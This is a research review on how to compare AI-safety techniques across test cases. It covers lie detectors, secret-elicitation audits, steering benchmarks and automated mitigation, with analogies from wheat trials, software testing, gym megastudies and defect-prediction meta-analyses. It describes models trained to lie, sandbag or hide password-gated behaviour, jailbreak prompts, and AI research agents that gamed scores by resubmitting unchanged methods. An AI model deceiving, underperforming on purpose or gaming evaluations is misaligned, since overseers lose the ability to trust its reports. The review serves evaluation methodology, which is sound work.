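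For lie detection, Wang and colleagues got an average AUC of 0.82 by simply asking each model whether its own statements were true. The best technique, asking a model with honesty training, reached only 0.88. Steering the model before asking gave 0.54, barely better than chance. They dropped probes after disappointing results in two settings, so the comparison of probes with the other techniques is incomplete.

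The error bars on these averages combine the standard errors within the five settings, which treats the settings as fixed. If the gain of 0.06 from the best technique varied between settings with a standard deviation of 0.1, the 95% interval for the average gain across new settings would be about ±0.12, and that average could easily be zero.

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested lie detectors on new kinds of lie. They collected about 200,000 examples from 12 settings and trained Gemma 3 models as detectors on half of the categories. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those categories but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking a model without this training.

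How well a detector worked on a new kind of lie depended on how similar that lie looked to the ones in its training data. A detector trained on models that denied being able to draw with text characters also caught models that deliberately played bad chess, but detectors trained on most other lies missed deliberate underperformance almost completely. A detector's average over the 12 settings therefore depends heavily on how many of them resemble its training data.

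Larger models often did better without any special training. When Hopkins and colleagues simply asked Qwen3-235B, it scored 0.98 to 0.99. However, Qwen seems to have judged its own answers rather than Gemma's, so part of the gap may come from the test cases.

Some evidence also comes from models that were not trained to lie for an experiment. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that asking a censored model to classify its own answers is again a strong baseline. Honesty training did better than this baseline for one Qwen model but not for another.

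All these scores depend on knowing which statements are lies. About a quarter of the labels in Hopkins and colleagues' data changed when GPT-5 checked them. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving) found that many models trained to lie may not believe the opposite of what they say, which makes earlier successes and failures of detectors hard to interpret. This may be a bigger problem for detectors that search a model's internals for a concealed belief, which may not exist, than for detectors that read the text, which may still recognise a false statement.

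### Three kinds of secret

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) introduced an earlier version of the setting with encoded instructions, along with two other types of model. One type hints at a secret word without saying it, and the other has learned the user's gender but denies knowing it. A small language model acts as the auditor and guesses the secret, with or without the output of a given technique.

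When the auditor asked about the secret directly, prefilling and user sampling had success rates above 90% for encoded instructions and gender. White-box tools helped less but still improved on plain questioning in both settings. Cywiński and colleagues describe the prefilling techniques as the best in all settings, but nearly every technique failed on the secret word. The training had specifically suppressed the English word, and modified versions of the same techniques did notably better.

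How well the white-box tools worked also depended on the question. In ordinary conversations the model has to use its secret, so traces of it appear in the model's internal activity. A model that refuses a direct question often doesn't need to use the secret, so there are few traces for these tools to detect.

An average over the three settings would have no clear meaning because the auditor has a 50% chance of guessing the gender correctly, but gets five attempts at the encoded instruction and one attempt at a word that could be almost anything.

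White-box tools looked better in an earlier draft of the paper. For that draft, Cywiński and colleagues had trained the gender and secret-word models without any unrelated conversations, which biased the models' internal activity towards the secret. This made white-box tools unrealistically effective on the secret word, and their advantage shrank once the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated data. As in the experiments with planted quirks, the way the models were trained affected some tools much more than others.

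### Steering towards 500 concepts

Steering typically adds a fixed set of numbers, a *steering vector*, to a model's internal activity. Daniel Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that the effect of a steering vector varies between datasets and between inputs. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering and related techniques on a much larger scale. It measured how well each method could make two Gemma 2 models mention a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while still answering an unrelated request, and how well each method could detect a concept in a text.

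Wu and colleagues worked at four sites, two layers in each model, with 500 concepts per site and 12 methods for each task. Nine methods took part in both. For steering, a language model graded whether the answer contained the concept, followed the request and was fluent, each from 0 to 2. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. The table shows the averages for seven of the nine methods:

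| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |

ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns one direction in the model's activations for both detection and steering. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

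The ranking of methods changes drastically between detection and steering. Linear probes are among the best detectors but nearly the worst at steering. Choosing the autoencoder feature with labelled data greatly improves detection but slightly worsens steering. A safety team that chose a steering method by how well it detects a concept would therefore choose badly.

The ranking of steering methods is quite stable across sites. If we divide the variance of the published averages as we did for the invented tables, the choice of method accounts for about 95%, the site for 1% and the interaction between them for 4%. This calculation excludes full fine-tuning, which has no results for the larger model. Prompting ranked first at three sites and was 0.003 behind a form of fine-tuning at the fourth. The 95% is partly due to the inclusion of several very weak methods. It is also based on averages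 over 500 concepts, which hide the differences between concepts.

Those differences are considerable. Difference in means scored 45% higher than the autoencoders on average but won on only 59% of the concepts, counting ties as half a win. The paper's text gives a slightly higher figure than its table. Some of the losses must be noise, since each concept's score is based on only five requests. Prompting beat the autoencoders on 94.5% of the concepts, so that result hardly depends on the choice of concept.

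For detection, ReFT-r1 was the best method at three of the four sites but sixth at the other, so it ranked third on average. Difference in means had the highest average although it was not the best at any site. The top three methods are too close to separate statistically, so these results illustrate what "best on average" means more than they show which method is better.

The detection task may also be too easy to reveal much about a model's internals. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914 without using those internals. Language models wrote the example texts with and without the concept, and the words they chose differ between the two sets.

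Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute the poor results for sparse autoencoders in *AxBench*. When they used labelled data to select and label the features, the autoencoders came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters and scored 0.615 in *AxBench*. Wu and colleagues had used automatic labels in *AxBench* and acknowledged that label quality explained part of the poor result. Much of the original gap may therefore reflect how researchers chose the features rather than what the autoencoders contain. LoRA itself scored well below prompting in *AxBench*, so coming close to LoRA doesn't show that autoencoders beat the best simple method.

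### Ten failures, each with its own search

In mitigation, researchers try to train a fault out of a model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking and social bias. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. For each method they proposed, they trained a small target model for about half an hour and saw its scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents produced 1,601 methods in total.

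Each benchmark score measures what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closes. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these scores, which favours balanced gains. Suppose one method closes 30% of the gap on each of three benchmarks, and another closes 80%, 10% and 0%. Both have an ordinary average of 30%, but the second method's geometric mean is zero.

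For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a further benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then picked one of the leading methods for each failure and tested it on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, where the gains persisted.

The agents settled on different methods for different failures. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals involved training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. For jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests, the agents combined safety training with direct changes to the model's internals.

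This doesn't show that each failure needs its own method. The agents followed the dominant literature on each problem, and the design is not crossed, since nobody tried the best method for sycophancy on power seeking or the reverse. The target model also changed with the failure, because Chen and colleagues picked models with much room for improvement.

Two other experiments suggest that a single solution can cover many failures. In one, agents reduced all ten failures together on two larger models, of 32 and 72 billion parameters. In the other, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for training data to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best of more than 50 attempts scored 65% on a test covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. It is unclear whether such a solution contains one idea that works on every failure or a separate remedy for each.

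As a side effect, the models became worse at following detailed instructions for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each decline was small enough to pass a check that would only catch losses of about 11 to 13 points or more. But ten declines out of ten are unlikely to be chance, even though the results are not fully independent, since the ten failures share five target models.

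### Defences against many attacks

The same question applies to defences, with attacks as the test cases. HarmBench, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024, compared many attacks and defences and found that none was uniformly effective. The ranking of defences could still be the same for every attack, because one defence could be the best against all of them and still fail against some. A developer whose model must withstand every attack may care more about a defence's weakest result than its rank.

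In their search for jailbreak defences, Chen and colleagues scored each candidate by a geometric mean across HarmBench and two other sets of attack prompts, which gave zero to any defence that didn't improve on all three. The winning defence also worked on StrongREJECT, a benchmark with a different kind of attack. All these prompts come from existing collections, so the scores don't measure how well the defence works against an attacker who adapts to it.

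### Why more datasets do not correct unequal tuning

Researchers often spend more effort on some methods than on others. Chen and colleagues' comparison of agents with human experts is an extreme example. They collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers for seven of the failures, about four per failure, and the best agent-made method beat the best human idea every time. But the experts could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues point out both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

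Trying many versions of a method raises its score partly because some versions are really better and partly because the best score tends to include some luck. If 150 versions were equally good and the noise in each score had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would still be about 8 points too high on average. The agents apparently tried to exploit this luck, since 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that Chen and colleagues confirmed consisted of resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score.

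EleutherAI, a research group, explored hundreds of detector variants on more than 30 datasets for a lie-detection competition. Testing the best variant on new data would remove the part of its score that came from luck, but the comparison would still be unfair to a rival method that nobody had tried to improve.

If one method has had more tuning than another, it may gain about the same number of points on every dataset, which looks exactly like a main effect of method in the analysis. Adding datasets makes the estimated lead more precise but does not remove the advantage from tuning, so an unfair comparison can be highly significant on a large benchmark. Kantamneni and colleagues discovered that the baseline behind their 19.6% win rate was weak only by improving it, and they ask researchers to put equal effort into optimising baselines. Wang and colleagues warn that some techniques in their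 study might have done better with dedicated development.

There can also be less independent evidence than the number of datasets suggests. Wang et al., Hopkins et al. and Chen et al. all use MASK, for example. Three of the studies that found sparse autoencoders less effective than simpler methods (Kantamneni et al., Wu et al. and Cywiński et al.) relied mainly on Gemma 2 models, for which ready-made autoencoders exist. Kantamneni et al. repeated their main results on a Llama model, and Cywiński et al. used Llama for one of their three settings, but a weakness in the Gemma autoencoders could still have affected all three studies.

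The datasets were not a random sample of the problems that matter. Kantamneni and colleagues had collected theirs for other purposes, and the *AxBench* concepts came from a public list of autoencoder features. Such choices can leave out the cases for which a method was designed. The Deception Team at FAR.AI argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that a model's answers may contain no evidence of a goal that it always denies, so only tools that read its internals could find it. The team trained a model that uses the word "incidentally" whenever it discusses physics and convincingly denies this unless the questioner gives a password. On a benchmark of such models, asking the model might no longer be a strong baseline. The team also concedes that researchers have hardly explored whether white-box detectors work on kinds of deception they weren't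 trained on.

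## Designed comparisons in crop science, software testing and behavioural science

Most of the datasets in the previous section existed before anyone planned to compare methods on them. Plant breeders, software engineers and behavioural scientists have run studies designed for such comparisons from the start, and each field arranges its methods and test cases differently.

### Fourteen varieties of wheat at eleven sites

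Before breeders release a new variety of wheat, they grow it beside its competitors at many sites, usually over several years. The varieties correspond to methods, and each combination of site and year, which breeders call an environment, corresponds to a test case. The plots of one variety at one site correspond to runs.

The analysis begins with an ordinary analysis of variance. *Assessing the role of genotype by environment interaction of winter wheat cultivars* reports trials in North China from 2014 to 2018. The 2014 trials had 14 varieties at 11 sites, with three plots of each variety per site. The table gives the shares of the variation in yield for these trials and for three other crops. The figures for the other crops come from *Deciphering genotype‐by‐environment interaction in new soybean lines based on multiple traits*, *Harnessing Sorghum Landraces to Breed High-Yielding, Grain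 Mold-Tolerant Cultivars With High Protein* and *Comparative Study of AMMI- and BLUP-Based Simultaneous Selection for Grain Yield*.

| Trial | Environment (%) | Variety (%) | Interaction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter wheat, 2014 | 48 | 13 | 16 |
| Winter wheat, 2015 to 2018 | 67 to 71 | 3 to 5 | 8 to 10 |
| Soybean | 66 | 4.5 | 30 |
| Sorghum | 35 | 24 | 30 |
| Finger millet | 7 | 52 | 38 |

In wheat and soybean, the growing environment matters far more than the variety, but this does not hold for finger millet. How much the environment matters also depends on the trait. *Genotype by environment interaction, correlation, AMMI, GGE biplot and cluster analysis* reports that, in a trial of 324 sorghum varieties, the environment accounted for 28% of the variation in grain yield but less than 1% of the variation in plant height.

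In all five years of the wheat trials, the interaction had a larger share than the varieties. Much of this difference arises because the interaction has more independent components. Fourteen varieties have 13 independent differences between them, and their interaction with 11 sites has 13 × 10 = 130 independent components. For 2014, dividing each share by its number of components gives 0.97% for varieties and 0.12% for the interaction. The generalizability coefficient *G*, which measures how reliably the trials rank the varieties, is one minus the ratio of the second number to the first, or 0.88. It is between 0.66 and 0.84 for the other four years.

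The varieties' share was four times as large in finger millet as in the 2014 wheat trial, yet *G* is 0.85, slightly lower than for the wheat. Each wheat value covers only one season, though, and a variety that did well across the region in a wet year may do badly in a dry one.

Breeders can also misjudge which question their analysis answers. *Forage yield stability of tall fescue genotypes across eight location-year combinations* compares the variation between varieties with the variation between plots and gets a ratio of 5.6, which applies only to the eight environments in the trial. Conclusions about other environments should rest on a comparison with the interaction between variety and environment, which gives a ratio of about 2.6 when calculated from the published figures.

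### Regressing each variety on the site average

The analysis of variance measures the size of the interaction but does not describe its pattern. In 1963, Finlay and Wilkinson proposed a simple description, which *Exploring genotype by environment interaction on cassava yield and yield related traits* sets out in two steps. Breeders first average the yields of all the varieties at each site and use that average as an index of how good the site is. They then draw a regression line for each variety, with the site index on the horizontal axis and the variety's own yield on the vertical axis:

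yield = overall mean + variety effect + slope × site effect + remainder

The slopes average 1. A variety with a slope of 1.5 gains one and a half tonnes when the site average rises by one tonne, so compared with other varieties it does well on good land and badly on poor land. A variety with a slope of 0.5 does the opposite. *Genotype by environment interaction and yield stability analysis of durum wheat* found slopes from −0.012 to 1.73 in Ethiopia, so one variety yielded about the same wherever it grew.

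Whether a flat line is desirable depends on what the breeder wants. *Developing high-quality value-added cereals for organic systems in the US Upper Midwest* calls a slope near zero static stability and a slope near one dynamic stability. A farmer worried about bad years may prefer static stability, but a variety that yields poorly at every site is also stable in this sense. Breeders therefore consider the slope together with the average yield. They also check the scatter around the line, because the yield of a variety with a slope of exactly 1 can still vary unpredictably from site to site.

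Applying this regression to Table 2, with the case averages as the index, gives a slope of 1.14 for Method A and 0.86 for Method B. The two lines account for only 110 of the 800 units in the interaction's sum of squares, or 14%. Method A did unusually well on Cases 1 and 3, one easy and one hard, and a straight line against difficulty can't capture that pattern. The regression works well only when the varieties respond differently to a general gradient from poor sites to good ones.

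*AuditBench* has such a gradient. From its hardest group of models to its easiest, the average success rate over all tools rises by 29 points, while the lead of scaffolded text completion over the default agent rises by at least 44. The slope for scaffolded text completion must therefore exceed the default agent's by about 1.5. A breeder would consider a crop variety with such a steep slope suited to good land. Slopes call for more caution with success rates than with yields, since every line has to flatten out near 0% and 100%.

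One weakness of the index is that it is calculated from the same varieties the breeder wants to describe. If most of the tools in a comparison prompt the target model to continue a text, models that respond to this will count as easy, and a different kind of tool will seem to behave oddly. With only two methods, the slopes are always equally far above and below 1, as they are here.

### The AMMI model

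Breeders who expect a more complicated pattern often use AMMI (additive main effects and multiplicative interaction). *Genotype X Environment Interaction and Stability of Quinoa (Chenopodium quinoa, Willd.) Genotypes* recommends it because analysis of variance cannot fully explain an interaction. The model keeps the main effects unchanged, subtracts them from the table of averages, and analyses the remainder for structure.

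It does this with principal component analysis, which gives each variety and each site a score. The predicted interaction for a variety at a site is the product of their scores. In Table 2, Method A can have a score of +1 and Method B −1, while the four cases score +10, −10, +10 and −10. The products reproduce all eight interactions exactly, including the pattern that the regression missed. One set of scores, called an axis, is always enough for two methods. With more methods, the analysis finds the axis that explains as much of the interaction as possible, then another for what is left, and so on.

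In the soybean trials, the first axis explained 49% of the interaction and the second explained 25%. Two scores for each variety and two for each site therefore capture about three quarters of the interaction. Breeders plot these scores on one chart, where a variety is well suited to the sites that lie in the same direction from the centre.

The scores have no labels, so breeders need other information to learn what an axis means. If the sites at one end are dry and those at the other end are wet, the axis probably relates to drought. The analysis will also produce axes from pure noise, because it only finds the best fit. Breeders therefore keep only the axes that pass a significance test or help predict results from plots left out of the calculation.

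### Different varieties for different regions

Knowing that wet fields yield more doesn't help a farmer choose seed for a dry field. The site effect cancels out when breeders compare two varieties at the same sites, as the difficulty of a test case does when evaluators compare two methods on it. Breeders therefore set the site effect aside, even when it makes up 70% of the variation. The GGE biplot (genotype plus genotype by environment), a popular chart, shows only the variety effects and the interaction between variety and site.

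The interaction can change which variety to recommend. Suppose that Cases 1 and 3 in Table 2 are northern sites and Cases 2 and 4 are southern ones. Growing Method A everywhere yields 55 on average, while growing A in the north and B in the south yields 60. Breeders look for groups of sites where the same varieties tend to yield the most, and recommend different varieties for each group.

Such advice works only if the pattern recurs. A variety that suits sandy soil will suit it next year as well, and the farmer knows what soil the farm has. A variety that suits a wet spring is harder to recommend, because nobody knows at sowing time whether the spring will be wet. Breeders repeat trials over several years because they cannot tell from a single season whether a variety consistently does well at a site or was responding to that year's weather.

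Long series of trials have gaps because breeders drop weak varieties and add new ones. *Trend, population structure, and trait mapping from 15 years*, a study of British winter wheat, restricted its stability analysis to the 95 varieties with at least three years of data. It found that yield and protein content were stable across environments, but Hagberg falling number, a measure of baking quality, was not. *Finlay–Wilkinson random regression for yield and yield stability prediction in cereals* (Sandro, Blancon and colleagues, 2026) examines a version of the regression for sparse data that also uses results from genetically related varieties.

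### Testing techniques, programs and programmers

How well a technique finds faults in software depends on the person using it, which adds a source of variation that wheat trials do not have. Basili and Selby (1985) crossed three techniques with several programs and 74 people in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, the report behind a well-known 1987 journal article. In *code reading*, people work out from the source code what a program does and compare the result with its specification. In *functional testing*, they choose inputs from the specification and run the program. In *structural testing*, they choose inputs that make every statement in the code run at least once.

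People remember a program's faults after searching it once, so each person used each of the three techniques on a different program, and the researchers varied the pairings from person to person. This design separates the average effect of a technique from the effects of programs and people, and it needs far fewer sessions than having every person use every technique on every program.

The programs were a text formatter, a plotting routine, a set of list-handling functions and a database program, with 34 faults in total. Basili and Selby used the faults programmers had made while writing the list functions and the database program. The other two programs contained both original and planted faults.

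The 32 professional programmers found 5.1 faults per program by code reading, 4.5 by functional testing and 3.3 by structural testing. In one group of students, code reading and functional testing were about equal and structural testing was worse. In a smaller group, the techniques did not differ significantly.

The program's share of the variance depends on whether results are measured as the number of faults found or as a percentage of the faults in the program. The professionals found on average 5.2 of the 7 faults in the list functions, 4.2 of 9 in the formatter and 3.4 of 12 in the database. The published averages imply that programs and techniques each accounted for about a sixth of the variance in the number of faults found. For the percentage found, programs accounted for about 48% of the variance and techniques for about 10%. The techniques rank in the same order on both measures.

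### The program, the type of fault and the tester

Basili and Selby found few significant interactions between techniques and programs, but the techniques did find different types of fault. An interface fault arises where one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about another. A control fault sends the program down the wrong path, and an omission is something the programmer forgot to write. The table gives the average percentage of faults found, over all three groups of people:

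| Type of fault | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54 | 55 | 41 |
| Interface | 47 | 31 | 25 |
| Control | 43 | 67 | 49 |
| Omission | 56 | 61 | 39 |

Code reading and functional testing are almost tied overall, but code reading leads by 16 points on interface faults and trails by 24 on control faults. Structural testing is weak on omissions because no input can run a statement that isn't there.

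The comparison by fault type is harder to interpret than the comparison by technique, because the fault types were unevenly spread over the programs. Six of the 13 interface faults were in one program, the list functions, so code reading's advantage on interface faults may be partly due to that program. The study also used only four programs. Its analysis treated the programmers as a sample but the programs as fixed, so the significance tests do not extend to other software.

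Other researchers repeated the experiment many times. Lott and Rombach (1996), in *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques*, survey four versions, whose results for code reading differ. In William Hetzel's 1976 experiment, readers did worse than testers, and results varied more between programs than between techniques. Glenford Myers used one program in 1978 and found no significant difference in effectiveness between techniques. The professionals in Basili and Selby's experiment did best by reading code.

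Erik Kamsties and Christopher Lott then added a step in which people traced each failure to its cause. In the second run of their experiment, the techniques did not differ significantly in how many failures people observed, but functional testers were the fastest. The programs did not differ significantly either, which is less surprising given that Kamsties and Lott had chosen three programs of similar length, with similar numbers of faults per line. Hetzel's longest program was more than twice as long as his shortest.

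The aim of repeating an experiment on testing techniques is to learn which conditions change the result, since there is no single accepted value to reproduce. Lott and Rombach contrast this with physics students measuring the charge of the electron, where a student who gets a value other than the accepted one has made a mistake.

*Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading* (Juristo, Vegas and colleagues, 2012) reports the largest series, with eight replications at four universities in Spain and Uruguay. Equivalence partitioning is a form of functional testing, and branch testing is a stricter form of structural testing in which every decision in the code must go each way at least once. On average, equivalence partitioning revealed 79% of the faults, branch testing 78% and code reading 47%.

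The scoring accounts for some of that gap, which looks like a large main effect. Testers got credit for running an input that made a fault visible, even if they didn't notice the failure, whereas code readers had to report the fault. Basili and Selby's testers noticed only 70% of the faults that their inputs exposed. If the students in the later study missed the same share, counting only the faults they noticed would lower their testing scores to about 55%, much closer to the code-reading scores.

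The technique interacted significantly with the program in seven of the eight replications. Code reading did worst on all three programs, but the gap was small on one that handles a tree of data and large on the other two. Juristo and colleagues found nothing special about the tree program, which is very similar to one of the other two. They suspect that the particular faults in the tree program were easier to see.

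The type of fault explained much less than they had hoped. Each program contained the same seven types, but faults of the same type often differed in difficulty between programs, and no pattern in these differences repeated across the replications. The two forms of testing did equally well on every type, and only code reading did better on some types than on others. A classification that seems sensible to programmers may therefore be of little use in predicting which technique will work. According to Juristo Juzgado and Vegas (2003), Wood and colleagues had concluded from an earlier replication that the ranking of the techniques depends on the program and the type of fault, and had suggested classifying faults by which techniques detect them.

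The results also depended on who did the testing. At the university whose students had hardly any programming experience, branch testing did worse than equivalence partitioning, perhaps because branch testing requires understanding the code. Experience may help explain why code reading came first among professionals with an average of ten years' practice and last among students. But the experiments also differed in their programs and scoring, so we can't tell how much of the reversal is due to the readers.

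Since the techniques miss different faults, Juristo and colleagues recommend combining code reading with one of the others. Testers can follow this advice without knowing in advance what type of fault a program contains.

### Fifty-four interventions in one gym chain

Behavioural scientists usually test one idea at a time, each in a different group of people and with a different measure of success. When two such studies disagree, readers can't easily tell whether the interventions or the populations differed, according to Scimex's *Which programs give gym-goers the biggest boost?*. Milkman, Gromet and colleagues (2021) proposed the *megastudy* in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*. A megastudy is a very large field experiment that compares many interventions in the same population on the same objectively measured outcome.

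Their example is a study that tested 54 ways of getting people to exercise more. More than 61,000 members of the fitness chain 24 Hour Fitness took part, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton business school's online magazine. The interventions included prompts to schedule visits, text-message reminders and small payments, and nearly half of them significantly increased attendance. Chance alone can't explain that result, because if none of the interventions had worked, only two or three of the 54 would have been expected to appear significant at the 5% level.

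The comparison between interventions is fair because members are assigned to them at random, so the groups differ only by chance. Any feature of the gym chain or the season affects all the groups. If the members who received no intervention happened to be unusually inactive, all 54 interventions would look too effective by the same amount, and their ranking would not change.

The top intervention's lead is probably partly luck, as it is for the best of many tuned versions of a method. With 61,000 people split among 54 interventions, each had about 1,100, so the order of neighbouring interventions in the ranking may mean little.

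The study's larger limit is that it covers only one setting. Like the four teams' audit of one model, it fills a single column of the table, so its data cannot separate an intervention's general quality from its interaction with this gym chain. A text message that works on people who have already paid for a membership may do nothing for people who have never been to a gym. Researchers could look for differences between younger and older members, but not between chains, countries or kinds of behaviour, because the data cover only one of each.

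Adding participants does not help with this, just as extra runs on the same test cases do not. The researchers could learn more only by running the same interventions in several populations, which would make the megastudy similar to a variety trial.

### The same designs with safety techniques

A variety trial of auditing tools would test every tool on models that differ in developer, size and training recipe, and researchers would repeat it with each new generation of models. *AuditBench* resembles one season of such a trial on one farm, since all its main models derive from a single base model. With more base models, the Finlay-Wilkinson slopes would show which tools lose their advantage as models become harder to audit. The AMMI scores might reveal groups of tools, such as those that suit models trained on documents and those that suit models trained on conversations.

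Regional recommendations would carry over only partly to AI auditing. Farmers can use them because they know where their farms are. Auditors often know how a developer trained a model, so a report could recommend a particular tool for a particular kind of training. But auditors do not know which behaviour a model is hiding, so recommending a tool for hidden flattery would be of little use. When the best tool depends on the hidden behaviour, the software engineers' advice to combine techniques is more practical.

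Breeders can also weigh the harvest on any field, whereas researchers can score an auditing tool only on models whose flaws they already know. If every tool finds nothing in a new model, the model may be harmless or very hard to audit, and researchers cannot calculate its site index.

In a safety version of the software experiments, different AI agents would replace the programmers. Each agent could use every tool on every model, because researchers can restart it with no memory of the last audit. This would show whether scaffolds help all agents or mainly those that use the plain tools badly, which *AuditBench* leaves open because it has a single main investigator. The faults are harder to supply. Basili and Selby could reuse real programming mistakes, and they chose a mixture based on earlier studies of which faults are common. Safety researchers have no comparable count of how often each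 kind of hidden behaviour arises in ordinary training, so they cannot weight their test cases in the same way.

The megastudy would be the easiest design to copy. Many research teams would each submit a technique, and an organiser would run them all on one fixed model with the same budget and scoring. A developer choosing a safeguard for that model needs little more. But the megastudy's 61,000 gym members were different people, so their results provide some evidence about the chain's other members. Thousands of runs on one model don't sample different models, so they don't provide the same kind of evidence about other models.

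The comparison with farming does not extend to sampling. A breeder can list the farms in a region, draw some at random and calculate how far their average is likely to be from the average for the whole region, but nobody can draw a sample of the flaws that future models will have. Developers change their training methods from one generation to the next, and they may train models in ways that defeat an existing tool, intentionally or not. The nearest parallel in farming is a fungus that evolves to infect a resistant variety, which is one reason breeders keep testing varieties that have already done best in trials. Safety researchers could likewise run old tools on each new generation of models and record how often the tools' ranking stays the same. This record would show how quickly past rankings have gone out of date, though the next change in training could still break the pattern.

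## Re-analyses of many published comparisons

In a designed experiment such as a variety trial, one team usually chooses the methods, the cases and the scoring. A meta-analysis pools the results of many published studies, so it covers the choices of many teams. It can show how much a method's score depends on who runs it, which *AuditBench* can't, and it can include more test cases than one team could test. But each team tried the methods it knew on the data it had, so many combinations of methods and cases are missing, and the effects of methods, cases and teams are hard to separate.

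### Six hundred attempts to predict software defects

Researchers in software defect prediction train classifiers to flag the parts of a software system that probably contain faults. The classifiers' inputs, called metrics, describe things such as the code's complexity, how often it has changed, or its developers' experience. *Researcher Bias* (Shepperd, Bowes and Hall, 2014) pooled 600 results from 42 studies published between 2002 and 2010 to find out why the results disagreed so much.

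The studies reported their results using different measures, and some common ones are misleading. For example, if 95% of components have no faults, a classifier that never flags anything is 95% accurate. Shepperd and colleagues therefore recalculated every result as a Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between predicted and actual faults, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for guessing. The average was 0.31, and some classifiers did worse than guessing.

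This recalculation relies on the published figures being correct. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) examines experiments from 2019 to 2023 because earlier checks suggested that papers in this field also contain errors.

Shepperd and colleagues labelled each of the 600 results with its classifier family (one of 8), dataset family (one of 24), metric family (one of 7) and research group (one of 23). They identified the research groups by linking co-authors. The results cover at most 2% of the 30,912 possible combinations of labels. The table gives each factor's share of the variance when analysed alone and when analysed together with the others.

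| Source | Alone (%) | Together (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Research group | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| Dataset | 31.0 | 11.2 |
| Group × classifier | | 6.6 |
| Metrics | 12.4 | 5.2 |
| Classifier | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| Group × dataset | | 1.0 |
| Residual | | 43.6 |

Shepperd and colleagues concluded that "it matters more who does the work than what is done." In the joint analysis, the research group explained about 25 times as much variance as the classifier, although most of the studies were designed to compare classifiers.

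The differences between classifier families are small in absolute terms and account for only 1.3% of the variance. The absolute size matters because a factor with a small share can still be important, as the first invented table of this report showed. The published sums of squares imply that, after adjustment for the other factors, a classifier family typically lies about 0.02 from the average on the correlation scale, compared with about 0.10 for a research group. However, the analysis puts all decision trees, for example, into a single family, so any difference between good and bad versions is counted in the residual.

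The interaction between group and classifier is a bigger problem for ranking classifiers. Its 6.6% is spread over 33 independent components and the classifier's 1.3% over seven, so both come to about 0.2% per component. The calculation used for the wheat trials then gives a generalizability coefficient *G* of about zero. This estimate is rough because the data are so uneven, but the data give no good reason to expect the best classifier family for these groups to be the best for another group.

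Shepperd and colleagues suggest two explanations for the differences between groups. Researchers may be expert in a favourite technique and less skilled with its rivals, or they may favour certain results without meaning to. As evidence of such bias in another field, they cite a review of animal experiments in emergency medicine, in which the odds of reporting an effect were 3.2 times as high when the researchers knew which animals had received the treatment (95% interval 1.3 to 7.7).

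### When each group has its own data

There is a third possibility, which a small invented example shows. Two groups report these scores with the same classifier:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group X | 80 | not tried |
| Group Y | not tried | 60 |

Group X may be 20 points better than Group Y, Dataset 1 may be 20 points easier than Dataset 2, or each difference may account for 10 points. All these explanations fit the table perfectly, and more results in the two filled cells wouldn't help distinguish them. If groups and datasets don't interact, a single result from one of the empty cells would be enough to tell them apart. If Group Y also scored 60 on Dataset 1, the gap would be due to the groups, and if it scored 80, to the datasets. If groups and datasets do interact, researchers need results from all four cells.

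Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Comments on "Researcher Bias"* that the real data have much of this structure. Of the 23 research groups, 13 used only one family of datasets, and nine of those used only NASA data, which offer just one kind of metric. Research group had an association of 0.56 with dataset and 0.65 with metrics, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

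When factors are associated, this kind of analysis of variance assigns their shared variance to whichever factor the analyst enters first. Shepperd and colleagues entered the factors in order of how much variance each explained alone, which put research group (31.01%) just ahead of dataset (31.00%). Together, the two explain 42.2% of the variance in the joint analysis. About 20% of the variance is therefore shared, and it was assigned to research group because of a difference of 0.01 percentage points. If dataset had been entered first, it would have been assigned 31.0% and research group 11.2%.

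Tantithamthavorn and colleagues ran the analysis with the factors entered in all 24 possible orders, using 1,000 resampled versions of the data for each order. Group and dataset had comparable effects overall, and both tended to appear larger when entered early. The order also affects the main figure for classifiers, which were entered last, so that figure includes only the variance the other three factors left unexplained.

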